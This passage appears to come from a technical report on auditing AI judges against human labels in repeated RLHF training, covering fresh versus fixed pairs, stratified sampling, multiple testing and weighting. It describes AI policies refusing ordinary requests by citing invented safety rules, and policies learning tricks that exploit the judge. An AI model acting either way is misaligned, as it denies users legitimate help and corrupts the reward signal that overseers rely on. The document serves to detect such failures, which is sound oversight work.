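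The consequences are worst when developers use old labels to decide whether a new policy is better. Suppose the judge prefers the new policy's response to the old policy's on 60% of prompts, and the judge's two error rates, measured on the fixed set, are both 25%. The formula gives a corrected win rate of $(0.60 + 0.75 - 1)/0.5 = 70\%$. Now suppose the new policy has learned a style the judge favors, so the judge recognizes 85% of the new policy's real wins but only 55% of its real losses. The true win rate is $(0.60 + 0.55 - 1)/0.4 = 37.5\%$. The new policy is worse than the old one, and the correction moved the estimate further from the truth, from 60% to 70%.

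Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in the biology data. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared labels widened the gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. On maths questions, the two models were practically equal and the judge's J values showed no clear difference, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Old labels can therefore be unsafe for a close comparison even when a check finds no clear difference in the judge's error rates.

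An estimator that used human labels on each model's own answers worked better. It correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, although it overstated the lead by about 10 points. Using this approach means collecting fresh human labels for each policy.

As a partial remedy, Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses. In the length example, this would fully explain the fall from 73% to 67%, because the judge's accuracy within each group never changed. Grouping only works for differences that the auditor has thought of and that occur in the old pairs, so it can't provide error rates for a type of response that didn't exist in round 1.

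### Two cases from repeated training

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven responses to each prompt, scores them, compares its own written judgments to decide which were better, and trains on the results. Training ran for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. Because the policy is also the judge, the judge changes every round. The developers trained the model's judging only in the first two rounds. In the last two they trained only its answers, but this still changed the network that did the judging.

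A fixed set makes sense in such a pipeline because there is always a new judge to test. The developers used 190 prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection with human rankings, and 580 responses to them. None of those responses came from the model in training, so the developers ran a second check on responses from the initial model, which they considered closer to what the judge would score during training. They had no human labels for these, so they used GPT-4's verdicts instead.

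So the human labels covered responses that the judge would never score in training, and the more relevant responses had only AI labels. Even those came from the model before its first round, so the second check also used a fixed set. Human labels on pairs from each round's model would have filled the gap. At 200 labels a round, the whole experiment would have needed 800, far fewer than the 35,000 responses the model generated in every round.

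The refusals with invented rules that Liu, Yu and colleagues found show the risk of a fixed set more clearly. Pairs collected before training would have contained almost none of these refusals, so the judge could have scored well on those pairs in every round. A stronger AI judge had also missed the problem, so only people reading fresh pairs would have caught it.

### Fresh pairs get harder

With fresh draws, agreement can fall from round to round even when the judge has not gotten worse. As a policy improves, its worst responses disappear, and the two responses in a pair become more alike. When developers collected human preferences in batches from successive versions of a chat model, the share of near-ties rose as the model improved. Landesberg's comparison of small and large quality gaps showed that judges do worse on such pairs.

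To see how large this effect can be, suppose the labelers in the invented pipeline also record how strongly they prefer their choice. The figures are invented but realistic:

| Strength of the human preference | Judge–human agreement | Share of pairs in round 1 | Share of pairs in round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 81% | 25% | 10% |
| Better | 67% | 25% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 61% | 25% | 35% |
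| Barely better or unsure | 55% | 25% | 35% |

Total agreement in round 1 is the plain average, 66.0%. In round 6 it is $0.10 \times 81 + 0.20 \times 67 + 0.35 \times 61 + 0.35 \times 55 = 62.1\%$. The total drops by almost four points, even though the judge is as accurate as before at every strength of preference.

The auditor can remove this effect by standardizing, a method that demographers use to compare death rates between countries with different age structures. The auditor measures agreement $A_k$ at each strength $k$ in the current round, then averages with fixed weights $w_k$ instead of the current shares:

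$$A_{\text{std}} = \sum_k w_k A_k.$$

With the round 1 shares as weights, the standardized figure for round 6 is 66.0%, the same as in round 1. Standardizing reduces precision only slightly. With 600 labels in round 6, the margin of error rises from about ±3.9 points for the raw figure to ±4.0 for the standardized one. The increase is larger if clear preferences become very rare, because a quarter of the weight then falls on a few pairs.

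The audit should still include the raw figure, because it estimates how many of this round's labels match what people prefer, and the policy trains on those labels, not on a standardized version of them. A drop caused by near-ties is less alarming than it looks, though, because people have little preference between the two responses in those pairs.

Standardizing also makes a real failure easier to see. Suppose that in round 6 the policy learns a trick that makes the judge choose the wrong response on 5% of pairs, all of them pairs where people strongly prefer the other response. In a sample of 600, that is 30 pairs. Raw agreement falls from 62.1% to 59.0%, which is within the margin of error. Agreement on pairs with a strong human preference falls from 81% to 53%, because that group contains only 57 other pairs. The standardized total falls from 66% to 59%. An auditor who looked only at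 the raw total could easily attribute the drop to harder pairs, but a sudden drop in agreement on pairs where people have a strong preference is a clear sign of a problem.

All this depends on collecting strength ratings starting in the first round, since recovering them later would require relabeling. Labelers who see better responses every week may also start to call a difference large that they would once have called slight, which would change the mix again. Relabeling a few dozen old pairs would show whether that has happened. Labelers also make mistakes on fresh pairs, and they may make more as the responses become harder to tell apart.

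### Pooling the rounds hides the newest one

A developer who draws fresh pairs every round can pool them and report a single agreement figure with a small margin of error. Ten rounds of 600 labels make 6,000, and at 75% agreement the margin is about ±1.1 points.

The pooled sample is larger but worse at detecting when agreement falls in the newest round, because nine tenths of it comes from policies that no longer exist. If agreement in that round falls by 10 points, from 75% to 65%, the pooled figure falls by only one point, to 74%, which is within its margin of error. The newest 600 labels alone have a margin of about ±3.8 points, so the 10-point fall stands out.

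Pooling only the last two rounds makes the same trade-off in a milder form. The margin shrinks to about ±2.5 points, but a 10-point fall in the newest round appears as a 5-point fall in the pooled result. This can help an auditor who is looking for a slow decline, but a sudden failure is still easier to see in the newest round alone.

However, the pool is very useful for comparing judges. If exactly one of two judges is right on 15% of the pairs, 6,000 shared pairs are enough to detect a difference of about 1.4 points between them. The pool also tests a candidate judge on responses from ten versions of the policy, a broader test than any single round provides. Results should still be reported separately for each round, since a new judge could be more accurate on the old pairs but less accurate on the recent ones.

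### Using both

In a pipeline that keeps training, the labeling budget should go to fresh pairs each round, because only a fresh draw can reveal that the policy is exploiting the judge. The auditor can still have a fixed set by reusing the 600 pairs labeled in round 1 from round 2 onward, until they go stale. All 600 labels in each later round can then go to new pairs, and the only extra cost is about $36 to run the judge on the old ones.

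Keeping old draws pays off most when the judge and the policy change in the same round. Suppose agreement on fresh pairs was 75% in round 4. In round 5 the developer brings in a new judge, and agreement on that round's fresh pairs is 74%. This looks like stability. But the auditor can also run each judge on the other round's pairs, with no new human labels:

| | Round 4 pairs | Round 5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
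| Old judge | 75% | 68% |
| New judge | 80% | 74% |

The new judge scores 5 or 6 points higher than the old one on either set of pairs. Both judges score lower on round 5's pairs than on round 4's, the old one by 7 points and the new one by 6, so switching to the better judge has hidden most of the drop. If the policy keeps moving in the same direction, a better judge may not be ready to offset the next drop.

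In this table, the difference between the two judges within a round is fairly precise because both judged the same pairs. The difference between rounds is less precise because it comes from two separate samples. Its margin of error is about 5 points, which the 7-point fall only just exceeds. Harder pairs may also explain part of the fall, so the auditor should standardize both rounds before attributing it to the judge.

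An intermediate design keeps the prompts and replaces the responses. Each round, the current policy answers the same 600 prompts, and both the judge and people label the new pairs. As in the experiment by Landesberg and Narayan, every policy answers the same prompts, so a change in the mix of prompts can't explain a difference between rounds. This design saves labels only if the judge tends to make mistakes on the same prompts in every round. If the correlation between rounds is 0.3, detecting a fall from 75% to 70% takes about 875 labels in each round instead of 1,250. But training prompts also change in many pipelines, and a repeated set would miss failures on the new ones.

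Instead of labeling 600 new pairs every round, auditors can label 1,200 every second round. This reduces the margin of error at 75% agreement from ±3.5 to ±2.5 points. But a failure that starts just after one draw affects two full rounds of training, or 40,000 labels in the invented pipeline, before anyone can see it. Since a policy can learn a new trick quickly and carry it into later rounds, a smaller draw every round is usually better. Even 200 labels are enough to detect a collapse in agreement while there is still time to hold the round back.

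## Stratifying by task category

Even a fresh draw of 600 pairs can miss a failure that affects only one kind of request. Safety-relevant requests make up 5% of the invented pipeline's pairs. If judge–human agreement on them falls from 75% to 60% but stays at 75% elsewhere, total agreement falls by only $0.05 \times 15 = 0.75$ points, to 74.25%. The margin of error is ±3.5 points, so the auditor would see nothing unusual. Reliably detecting a 0.75-point drop would take about 26,000 labels, more than the number of pairs in the round. The policy would train on about 400 safety labels that people disagree with, up from 250.

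To catch this, the auditor can stratify, which means dividing the pairs into groups called strata, drawing a set number from each, and reporting agreement for each stratum and overall.

Some evidence suggests that a weak category matters more for training than its share of the data would imply. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to train nine versions of one small Llama model, then collected about 12,000 votes on the results from visitors to Chatbot Arena. They also measured how well each reward model matched human preferences in six categories, including maths and coding. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. With only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. But Frick and colleagues offer a plausible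 explanation, which is that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

### How uneven judges are

The judge that Lee and colleagues tested matched human preferences 9 points more often on summaries than on helpfulness. More recently, Yang and colleagues compared judges across whole datasets, not task categories. Their best judge on Chatbot Arena pairs matched people 74.2% of the time, while a different judge did best on PandaLM, another broad set of human-labeled pairs, at 85.7%. No judge they tested led on every dataset. Replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with a 32-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on the Arena pairs from 62.5% to 68.8% but left it about the same on PandaLM (77.9% and 76.9%). A new judge can therefore improve accuracy in one category without improving it in another.

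Agreement between people also varies by category. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected human preferences on 40,476 pairs, with at least three labelers for each. Agreement between labelers, measured with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, was about 0.90 for general, science and coding tasks and 0.86 for tasks in languages other than English. The researchers had already removed outlying labels, which raised these figures. The multilingual preferences also clustered near a tie, while the others were mostly clear. Wang and colleagues offer two possible reasons: a different company supplied the multilingual labelers, and the multilingual prompts may have been easier. An auditor who finds a judge doing worse in one category should check for differences in labelers and prompt difficulty before blaming the judge. The dataset doesn't cover safety,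 since its developers filtered out potentially unsafe prompts.

Larger gaps appear in data where the label isn't a human preference. Most labels in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reflect correctness or compliance with a rule. The benchmark asks a judge to find the one good answer among four, so guessing gets 25%. Claude Opus 4 scored 89.5% on safety and 74.9% on maths, but only 41.9% on precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.1%, 89.8% and 61.9% on the same categories. Newer models have replaced both, but the comparison still shows that two judges with similar averages (76.5% and 79.5%) can have different weaknesses.

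Two studies looked at safety judgments. Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, wrote requests for help with research misconduct in four framings, from open to disguised, plus a legitimate version. AI judges decided whether each response complied or refused. Three people then labeled 1,000 responses, 200 for each framing, and the researchers compared GPT-5.5's decisions with the majority view:

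| Framing of the request | GPT-5.5 matches the human majority | All three people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Overt | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Covert | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Most covert | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Benign | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| All | 90.8% | 88.3% |

The overall 90.8% averages over a 21-point gap between benign and covert requests. Few auditors would have guessed that the judge would do worst on covert requests, because it did very well on the most heavily disguised requests. People also disagreed most on covert requests, so part of the gap comes from hard cases rather than a bad judge. A second AI judge would have only slightly exposed the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 agreed on 92.4% of covert responses, compared with 96% to 99% for the other framings, although each matched the human majority on only about 77% of covert responses.

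In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used an AI judge to sort responses into six types, including safe help, which they defined as limited assistance that steers toward a safer alternative. One person labeled 105 responses without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed on 72 (69%). They agreed on 35 of the 38 responses that the person labeled compliance, 18 of 21 refusals and 14 of 15 clarifying questions, but only 5 of 27 cases of safe help. The judge labeled 15 of the remaining 22 safe help cases as compliance.

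Some of that failure may come from errors in the person's labels. When Gupta and Tanwisuth rechecked the 15 responses, seven contained no visible refusal or limit, so the safe-help label was doubtful. Still, the gap is far too large to be chance, even with 27 responses. A judge that can't tell safe help from compliance could easily choose the wrong response in a preference pair that offers one of each. Neither safety study used preference data, so their figures can't predict agreement on safety pairs, but they are a reason to measure that agreement separately.

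### Defining the strata

Each pair must belong to exactly one stratum, and the auditor should fix the list of categories before seeing any gold labels. Otherwise, the auditor could keep trying new categories until one shows a failure by chance. If an auditor tries 20 unrelated ways of dividing the labels and tests each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a failure even if the judge is equally good everywhere.

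The auditor should assign each pair to a category by its prompt rather than its responses, because both responses share the prompt and the policy can't change it. Suppose the policy starts refusing essay requests by citing an invented safety rule. If the auditor assigned pairs by response, many of these would move from writing to safety, and the failure in writing would be harder to see. Similarly, the safe-help group in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study could not have been a stratum, because nobody knew which responses belonged to it until a person had labeled them.

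All 20,000 prompts need a category so that the auditor knows the size of each stratum. A classifier can assign most of these, as it did for Malik and colleagues, who combined one with manual inspection. Its mistakes put some prompts in the wrong category but don't bias the overall result, provided that the auditor uses the classifier's counts as the stratum sizes and keeps each pair in the stratum it was drawn from, even if a labeler thinks it belongs elsewhere. A new version of the classifier can shift category results even when the judge hasn't changed, so the auditor should either keep the old version or reclassify earlier rounds with the new one.

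Some prompts fit two categories. For example, a request for a script that collects strangers' home addresses is both coding and safety-relevant. Frick and colleagues let a prompt count in several categories, which is fine for reporting, but overlapping categories can't be added up to a total. A simple solution is to assign each prompt to one category using a fixed order of priority, with safety first, then maths, coding, writing and chat. The script request goes into safety, where pairs are scarce and mistakes matter most, and a second tag records that it is also a coding task. In this pipeline, prompts that fit no other category go into general chat. If their number grows, the list needs a new category.

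The labeling budget limits the number of useful strata, and 600 labels can support about five or six at most. If the labels are split evenly and agreement is 75%, the margin of error in each stratum is about ±8 points with five strata, ±11 with ten, and more than ±15 with twenty. At that level, the auditor could barely distinguish a good judge from one that is close to guessing.

### Three ways to divide 600 labels

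When strata have different sampling rates, the auditor has to weight them to get the total. If $W_h$ is stratum $h$'s share of all pairs, $n_h$ its number of human labels and $A_h$ its agreement, the total and its variance are

$$A = \sum_h W_h A_h, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(A) = \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{A_h(1-A_h)}{n_h}.$$

The table shows three ways to divide the labels, with their margins of error, assuming 75% agreement in every category:

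| Category | Share of pairs | Proportional | Equal | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 50% | 300 (±4.9) | 120 (±7.7) | 200 (±6.0) |
| Writing | 20% | 120 (±7.7) | 120 (±7.7) | 100 (±8.5) |
| Coding | 15% | 90 (±8.9) | 120 (±7.7) | 100 (±8.5) |
| Maths | 10% | 60 (±11.0) | 120 (±7.7) | 100 (±8.5) |
| Safety-relevant requests | 5% | 30 (±15.5) | 120 (±7.7) | 100 (±8.5) |
| Weighted total | 100% | ±3.5 | ±4.4 | ±3.8 |

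For the mixed allocation, the sum of $W_h^2/n_h$ is $0.5^2/200 + (0.2^2+0.15^2+0.1^2+0.05^2)/100 = 0.002$. Multiplying by $0.75 \times 0.25$ gives a variance of 0.000375, and 1.96 times its square root is 3.8 points.

Equal allocation is the standard choice when every stratum needs about the same precision, as *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) notes. The paper spreads human labels evenly across the levels of an AI judge's scores and warns that the results describe that sample, not average agreement on the raw output. An equal sample across task categories has the same limitation. Suppose safety is one of five categories but only 5% of the data, and agreement is 60% on safety and 75% on the rest. The equal sample averages 72%, while agreement weighted by each category's share of the data is 74.25%.

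How many safety labels does it take to notice the fall from 75% to 60%? As with the total, a comparison with a fixed reference needs fewer labels than one with last round's sample:

| Safety labels a round | Chance of detecting the fall against a fixed 75% | Chance against last round's sample |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 48% | 24% |
| 60 | 74% | 43% |
| 100 | 91% | 63% |
| 120 | 95% | 71% |

With proportional allocation, the auditor would miss the fall to 60% about half the time, even with a fixed reference. Agreement would have to drop by about 23 points, to 52%, for the auditor to detect the change reliably with 30 labels, and 52% is close to chance. The mixed allocation detects the fall to 60% nine times in ten and adds only 0.3 points to the margin of error on overall agreement. It suits this pipeline better than equal allocation, which improves detection on safety slightly but makes the figure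 for chat, half of the training data, less precise.

The mixed design also costs more per label, because it moves 100 labels from chat, mostly to maths and safety, which often need expert labelers. If money is short, the auditor can cut coding or writing back to 70 or 80 labels before cutting any from safety.

### Why Neyman allocation doesn't protect the weakest category

Survey statisticians have a formula for dividing a sample so that the total is as precise as possible. Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation:

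$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_j W_j S_j}, \qquad S_h = \sqrt{A_h(1-A_h)}.$$

Here $S_h$ measures how much the outcome varies within the stratum. For agreement, it is largest at 50%, where each pair is a coin toss, and zero at 100%. If agreement is the same everywhere, Neyman allocation is just proportional allocation. Suppose instead that agreement varies as follows:

| Category | Agreement | Proportional | Neyman |
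|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 70% | 300 | 316 |
| Writing | 65% | 120 | 131 |
| Coding | 80% | 90 | 83 |
| Maths | 85% | 60 | 49 |
| Safety-relevant requests | 90% | 30 | 21 |

Neyman allocation reduces the total's margin of error from 3.50 to 3.48 points. The gain is tiny because $S_h$ changes slowly, from 0.5 at 50% agreement to 0.3 at 90%. In exchange, the auditor loses nearly a third of the safety labels, because the judge did well on safety in the past. If the policy then learns to exploit the judge on safety requests, the remaining 21 labels are too few to detect it reliably. The formula minimizes the total's margin of error, and safety errors barely affect the total because safety has a weight of only 5%.

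The formula also needs $S_h$ before anyone has labeled the pairs. *Position* (2025), which concerns repeated queries to a model rather than human labels, proposes taking a small pilot sample first. *TS-Neyman* updates its estimates as labels arrive and keeps sampling strata whose spread is still uncertain. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) estimates the spread from the judge's own outputs and gives each stratum at least two labels. An audit that runs every round can estimate $S_h$ from the previous round's agreement, which is good enough because the formula's gain is so small.

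### When strata save labels

Stratifying pairs by topic also adds little precision to the overall agreement estimate when the sample is allocated proportionally instead of by Neyman's formula. With the agreement rates in the last table, the margin of error for 600 pairs is 3.55 points with a simple random sample and 3.50 with a proportional stratified sample. Stratifying makes the overall estimate much more precise only when agreement differs greatly between strata.

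*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, by Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, reports much larger savings from a different kind of stratum, the grade assigned by the language model. The models graded how relevant a document is to a search query, on a scale of three or four levels. To compare this stratification with simple random sampling, the researchers simulated an audit by drawing existing human labels one at a time until the margin of error on the model's average error fell to 0.05.

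For Llama 3.1 8B on the TREC Robust 2004 collection, the number of human labels needed fell from 1,045 to 246. For Mistral 7B on the TREC Deep Learning 2019 collection, it fell only from 1,016 to 794. The biggest saving, about 86%, came from combining the grade with the probability the model gave it, which reduced the number needed for Qwen3 30B on the Robust collection from 824 to 115. More strata didn't always help. In one case, moving from five to seven raised the number needed from 818 to 879. The published results average ten simulated audits for each setting and don't include how often the intervals contained the true value.

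Stratifying saved fewer labels, and sometimes required more, when Merlo and colleagues estimated Cohen's kappa. On the two Deep Learning collections, using a stratum for each grade saved up to 20% of the labels. On the Robust collection, it required more labels than simple random sampling for all three models (1,782 instead of 1,298 for Mistral). Merlo and colleagues attribute this to uneven strata, since the models had marked over 85% of the documents as irrelevant. Their kappa formula also works only when the strata are the assigned labels, so it can't be used with task categories. An auditor of preference pairs can avoid this problem by estimating raw agreement, which is a simple weighted average and converts directly to kappa when the responses are in random order.

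Relevance grades made good strata because the models were much more reliable on some grades than on others. The label on a preference pair records only whether the judge chose the first or second response. When the responses are in random order, that gives almost no information about whether the choice was right, so savings of 86% are unlikely to carry over to preference data. The judge's confidence is more promising, and the auditor can use it to choose pairs within each category, but the savings will probably still be modest. Kim calculated that varying the rate of human review between strata saved up to 12.9% of the human budget in a case where the AI's ratings predicted human ratings very well in one stratum and badly in another.

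Task strata are therefore worth having for the category results they provide, and a more precise total is at most a small bonus.

### Testing five categories at once

Each additional category tested adds another chance of a false alarm. If the auditor tests five categories at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks bad by luck is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%, in each round and 92% over ten rounds.

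Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round at or below 5%. The auditor first calculates a p-value for each category, which is the probability of a result at least that far from 75% if the true agreement is 75%. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 divided by five. If it is, the next smallest must be below 0.05 divided by four, and so on. The auditor stops at the first one that fails, and every remaining category counts as showing no clear change. Here is an invented round with the mixed allocation:

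| Category | Labels | Agreement | p-value | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-relevant requests | 100 | 62% | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Maths | 100 | 66% | 0.038 | 0.0125 |
| Coding | 100 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.017 |
| Writing | 100 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.025 |
| General chat | 200 | 74.5% | 0.87 | 0.050 |

Safety passes the threshold, so its alarm stands. Maths would have triggered an alarm at the 5% level if it had been the only category tested, but with five tests, its result is not unusual enough to trigger one. Yang and colleagues applied the same correction to 18 comparisons between successive judge versions, and only two remained significant.

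The correction also makes real failures harder to detect. With a threshold of 0.01, the chance of detecting a fall to 60% drops from 91% to 78% with 100 labels, and from 48% to 27% with 30 labels. Raising that chance back to 90% would take about 135 labels.

Holm's correction reduces false alarms but makes real failures easier to miss. This is a bad tradeoff for safety, because a missed failure means training on hundreds of wrong labels, while a false alarm only requires a few dozen extra ones. The auditor can decide in advance to test safety at the full 5% level and apply Holm's correction only to the other four categories. The chance of at least one false alarm then rises to as much as 10% a round, which is acceptable if the first response to an alarm is to label more pairs.

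### Categories too small to test

Suppose the auditor also wants a figure for medical questions, which are 1% of the pairs. With 20 labels, the margin of error at 75% agreement is ±19 points. The auditor could merge medical questions with a similar category, such as legal questions, if the judge is likely to make the same kind of mistakes on both. The auditor could also combine several rounds, but would then take longer to discover a new failure.

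Statisticians also use shrinkage, which pulls a small category's result toward the overall figure:

$$A_h^{\text{shrunk}} = B\,A_h + (1-B)\,A, \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_h}.$$

Here $\tau$ is how much true agreement typically varies between categories, and $\sigma^2/n_h$ is the sampling variance of the category's result. The fewer labels a category has, the less its own result counts. Suppose $\tau$ is 5 points, overall agreement is 75%, and the judge matches people on 11 of 20 medical pairs, or 55%. Then $B$ is about 0.21 and the shrunk figure is 71%. With 100 labels and the same 55% agreement, the shrunk figure would be 64%.

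Shrunk figures are, on average, closer to the truth than raw ones, which makes them useful for ranking many small categories. They are poor at flagging a large drop in one category, because the calculation assumes that categories usually differ by about 5 points and so attributes a 20-point drop mostly to chance. That assumption fails when a policy has just learned an exploit in one category. When 11 of 20 medical pairs match, the sensible response is to label another 50 to 80, which is cheap and gives a far more reliable answer than a formula can.

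### Language, length and strength of preference

A judge's errors may depend on the style of the responses rather than their topic. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested reward models on pairs at three levels of difficulty, based on whether style helped or misled. On the hard pairs, where style favored the worse answer, most models did no better than guessing. One of the best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on only 28% of hard maths pairs and 31% of hard coding pairs. Averaging the easy and hard pairs within each topic would have hidden these failures, though the pairs were not human preference data.

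Crossing every such division with topic would leave too few labels in each group. For example, splitting 600 labels across five topics and three languages makes 15 groups of 40, each with a margin of ±13 points. Sampling by topic and then breaking the same 600 labels down by language alone, or by length difference alone, works better. A combination should be its own stratum only if there is already reason to worry about it. Raj and colleagues found an extraction failure in Indic languages, so a developer of a similar model should make extraction in those languages a separate stratum.

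Strata also have to be based on properties the auditor knows before labeling. Language and the difference in length are known for all 20,000 pairs, so either could define strata. The strength of the human preference is known only after people have labeled a pair, so the auditor can use it only to break down the results.

These breakdowns need weights because, with the mixed allocation, the auditor labels one in 50 chat pairs but one in 10 safety pairs. To estimate agreement on all pairs with a large length difference, each labeled chat pair has to count five times as much as each labeled safety pair. A pair's weight is one divided by its inclusion probability, the known chance that it is selected for labeling. Without the weights, the result would mostly reflect the small categories.

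### Failures that no category catches

A list of categories covers only what its makers thought of. Nobody would have included a category for refusals that cite an invented rule, for example, and such refusals could appear under any topic.

The best way to find these failures is to read the disagreements. At 75% agreement there are about 150 of them, which one person can read in a day or two. The reader writes a few words on what the judge seems to have rewarded in each one, without choosing from a list, and then groups similar notes. Labelers can help by giving a short reason for each choice, as Wang and colleagues required. Some of the agreements are worth reading too, since a judge can pick the right response for a bad reason.

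If a failure affects 3% of a category, 100 random labels from that category have a 95% chance of including at least one example. If 200 chat labels contain none, the failure could still affect up to about 1.5% of chat, or 150 pairs in a round. A proportional sample would include 300 chat labels and lower that limit to 100 pairs, so moving labels to the small categories makes rare chat failures easier to miss.

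A pattern that an auditor finds by reading disagreements is a hypothesis, because the auditor chose it after seeing the labels. Suppose 14 of the 150 disagreements involve answers with a table that nobody asked for. The auditor should write down a rule to identify such answers, count how many of the 20,000 pairs contain one, and have people label 50 to 100 new pairs from that group. If agreement is also low on these, unrequested tables can become a tag in every later audit, or a stratum if they are common enough to justify a separate set of human labels.

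## Selecting pairs within a category

Under the mixed allocation, the auditor has 200 labels for 10,000 chat pairs and must decide which pairs people will label. A simple random draw gives every pair the same chance of selection. Aimed selection favors pairs on which the judge is more likely to be wrong, usually because its confidence appears low or a second judge picks the other response. Aimed selection finds more errors per label, but it distorts the agreement figure unless the auditor knows every pair's chance of selection and corrects for it.

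An auditor can measure a judge's confidence in several ways. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* used the probabilities that a Mistral model assigned to its possible verdicts, and prompted a Qwen model to report its probabilities as numbers. Both models judged every pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time. For a judge that scores responses one at a time, the auditor can use the gap between the two scores.

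### What aiming finds and what it distorts

Suppose the judge is confident on 80% of pairs and matches people on 85% of them. On the other 20% it is unsure and matches people on only 55%. True agreement is $0.8 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 55 = 79\%$. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the round's 20,000 pairs as one category with 600 labels. The table shows what the auditor should expect from four ways of dividing them:

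| Confident pairs labeled | Unsure pairs labeled | Disagreements found | Unweighted agreement | Weighted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 120 | 126 | 79% | 79% (±3.1) |
| 300 | 300 | 180 | 70% | 79% (±3.4) |
| 60 | 540 | 252 | 58% | 79% (±7.3) |
| 0 | 600 | 270 | 55% | No estimate possible |

An even split finds 54 more disagreements than a proportional one, which helps anyone who wants to read them. But the unweighted figure of 70% is 9 points too low and might lead an auditor with a minimum of 75% to hold back a good round.

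### Weighting by inclusion probability

With an even split, the auditor labels 300 of 16,000 confident pairs and 300 of 4,000 unsure ones. The inclusion probabilities are therefore 1.875% and 7.5%, so each labeled confident pair represents about 53 pairs and each labeled unsure pair about 13. Dividing each result by its inclusion probability restores the right balance:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{a_i}{\pi_i}.$$

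Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the round, $S$ is the set of labeled pairs, $\pi_i$ is the inclusion probability of pair $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the judge matches the gold label and 0 if not. The judge matches the gold label on 255 of the confident pairs and 165 of the unsure ones, so the estimate is $(255/0.01875 + 165/0.075)/20{,}000 = 79\%$.

The formula works only if every pair had some chance of selection. If the auditor labels only the 600 pairs where the judge's confidence is lowest, every other pair has an inclusion probability of zero, and weighting can't make up for their missing labels. Hand-picked pairs have no known probability. The sampling program should record each pair's probability when it draws the sample, because it may be impossible to work out later.

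Very unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. Landesberg and Narayan use a standard formula for the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \text{CV}^2}.$$

CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. It is 0.6 for the even split, which gives an effective sample size of 441. For the split of 60 and 540, the effective size is only 93. The formula underestimates the effective size here because it ignores how agreement differs between the two groups. Judged by margin of error, the even split is as precise as about 544 random labels and the 60/540 split is as precise as about 120, although each sample has 600 labels.

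A pair with a one-in-1,000 chance of selection represents 1,000 pairs, so its label alone can move the round's estimate by 5 points. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), Li, Zrnic and Candès attribute the poor results of some aimed samples to such extreme probabilities and fix the problem by mixing aimed and uniform sampling. The auditor can do the same by drawing half of the labels uniformly at random. Every pair then has at least a 1.5% chance of selection, and no label represents more than 67 pairs.

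Weighting can't make labels from an earlier round usable either. Landesberg and Narayan tried to evaluate new policies by reweighting an old policy's responses. Even after adjustments had raised the effective sample size above 80% of the actual one, the method ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about the same as chance. The old policy had rarely produced the kind of response typical of the new ones, so there was too little to reweight.

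### Where to aim for a precise estimate

In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Zrnic and Candès propose labeling pairs more often when a model's prediction is uncertain, then weighting the results. To estimate agreement most precisely, the probability of selecting a pair should be proportional to the standard deviation of its outcome, as in Neyman allocation between categories. The standard deviation is 0.36 for confident pairs and 0.50 for unsure ones, so the auditor should sample unsure pairs at only 1.4 times the rate of confident ones. With 600 labels, the best split is about 445 confident pairs and 155 unsure ones, which reduces the margin of error from 3.11 points to 3.08. Sampling unsure pairs much more heavily than this can help find faults, but it usually makes the agreement figure less precise.

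Real confidence scores are also less reliable than the ones in this example. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, compared several ways of choosing items for human labeling, using synthetic data with three simulated judges. Choosing items on which the judges were uncertain took about as many labels as uniform sampling, and choosing items on which they disagreed did markedly worse. A rule that used earlier human labels to learn where human outcomes varied most saved 10.4% of the labels. These results come from one artificial population, so choosing by disagreement may work better on real pairs.

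Overconfident judges are a particular danger. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* shows this on AttributedQA, which tests whether a system's answers are supported by the evidence they cite. In one system's highest-scoring group, the automatic scores were close to 1, but people found only 77% of the answers supported. A rule that relied on the scores cut this group's labels from 25 to 5, and the mean squared error of the overall estimate rose by 71.7%. The same rule reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, in one case by almost half. Making the judges' probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while making them more moderate reduced it in 20.

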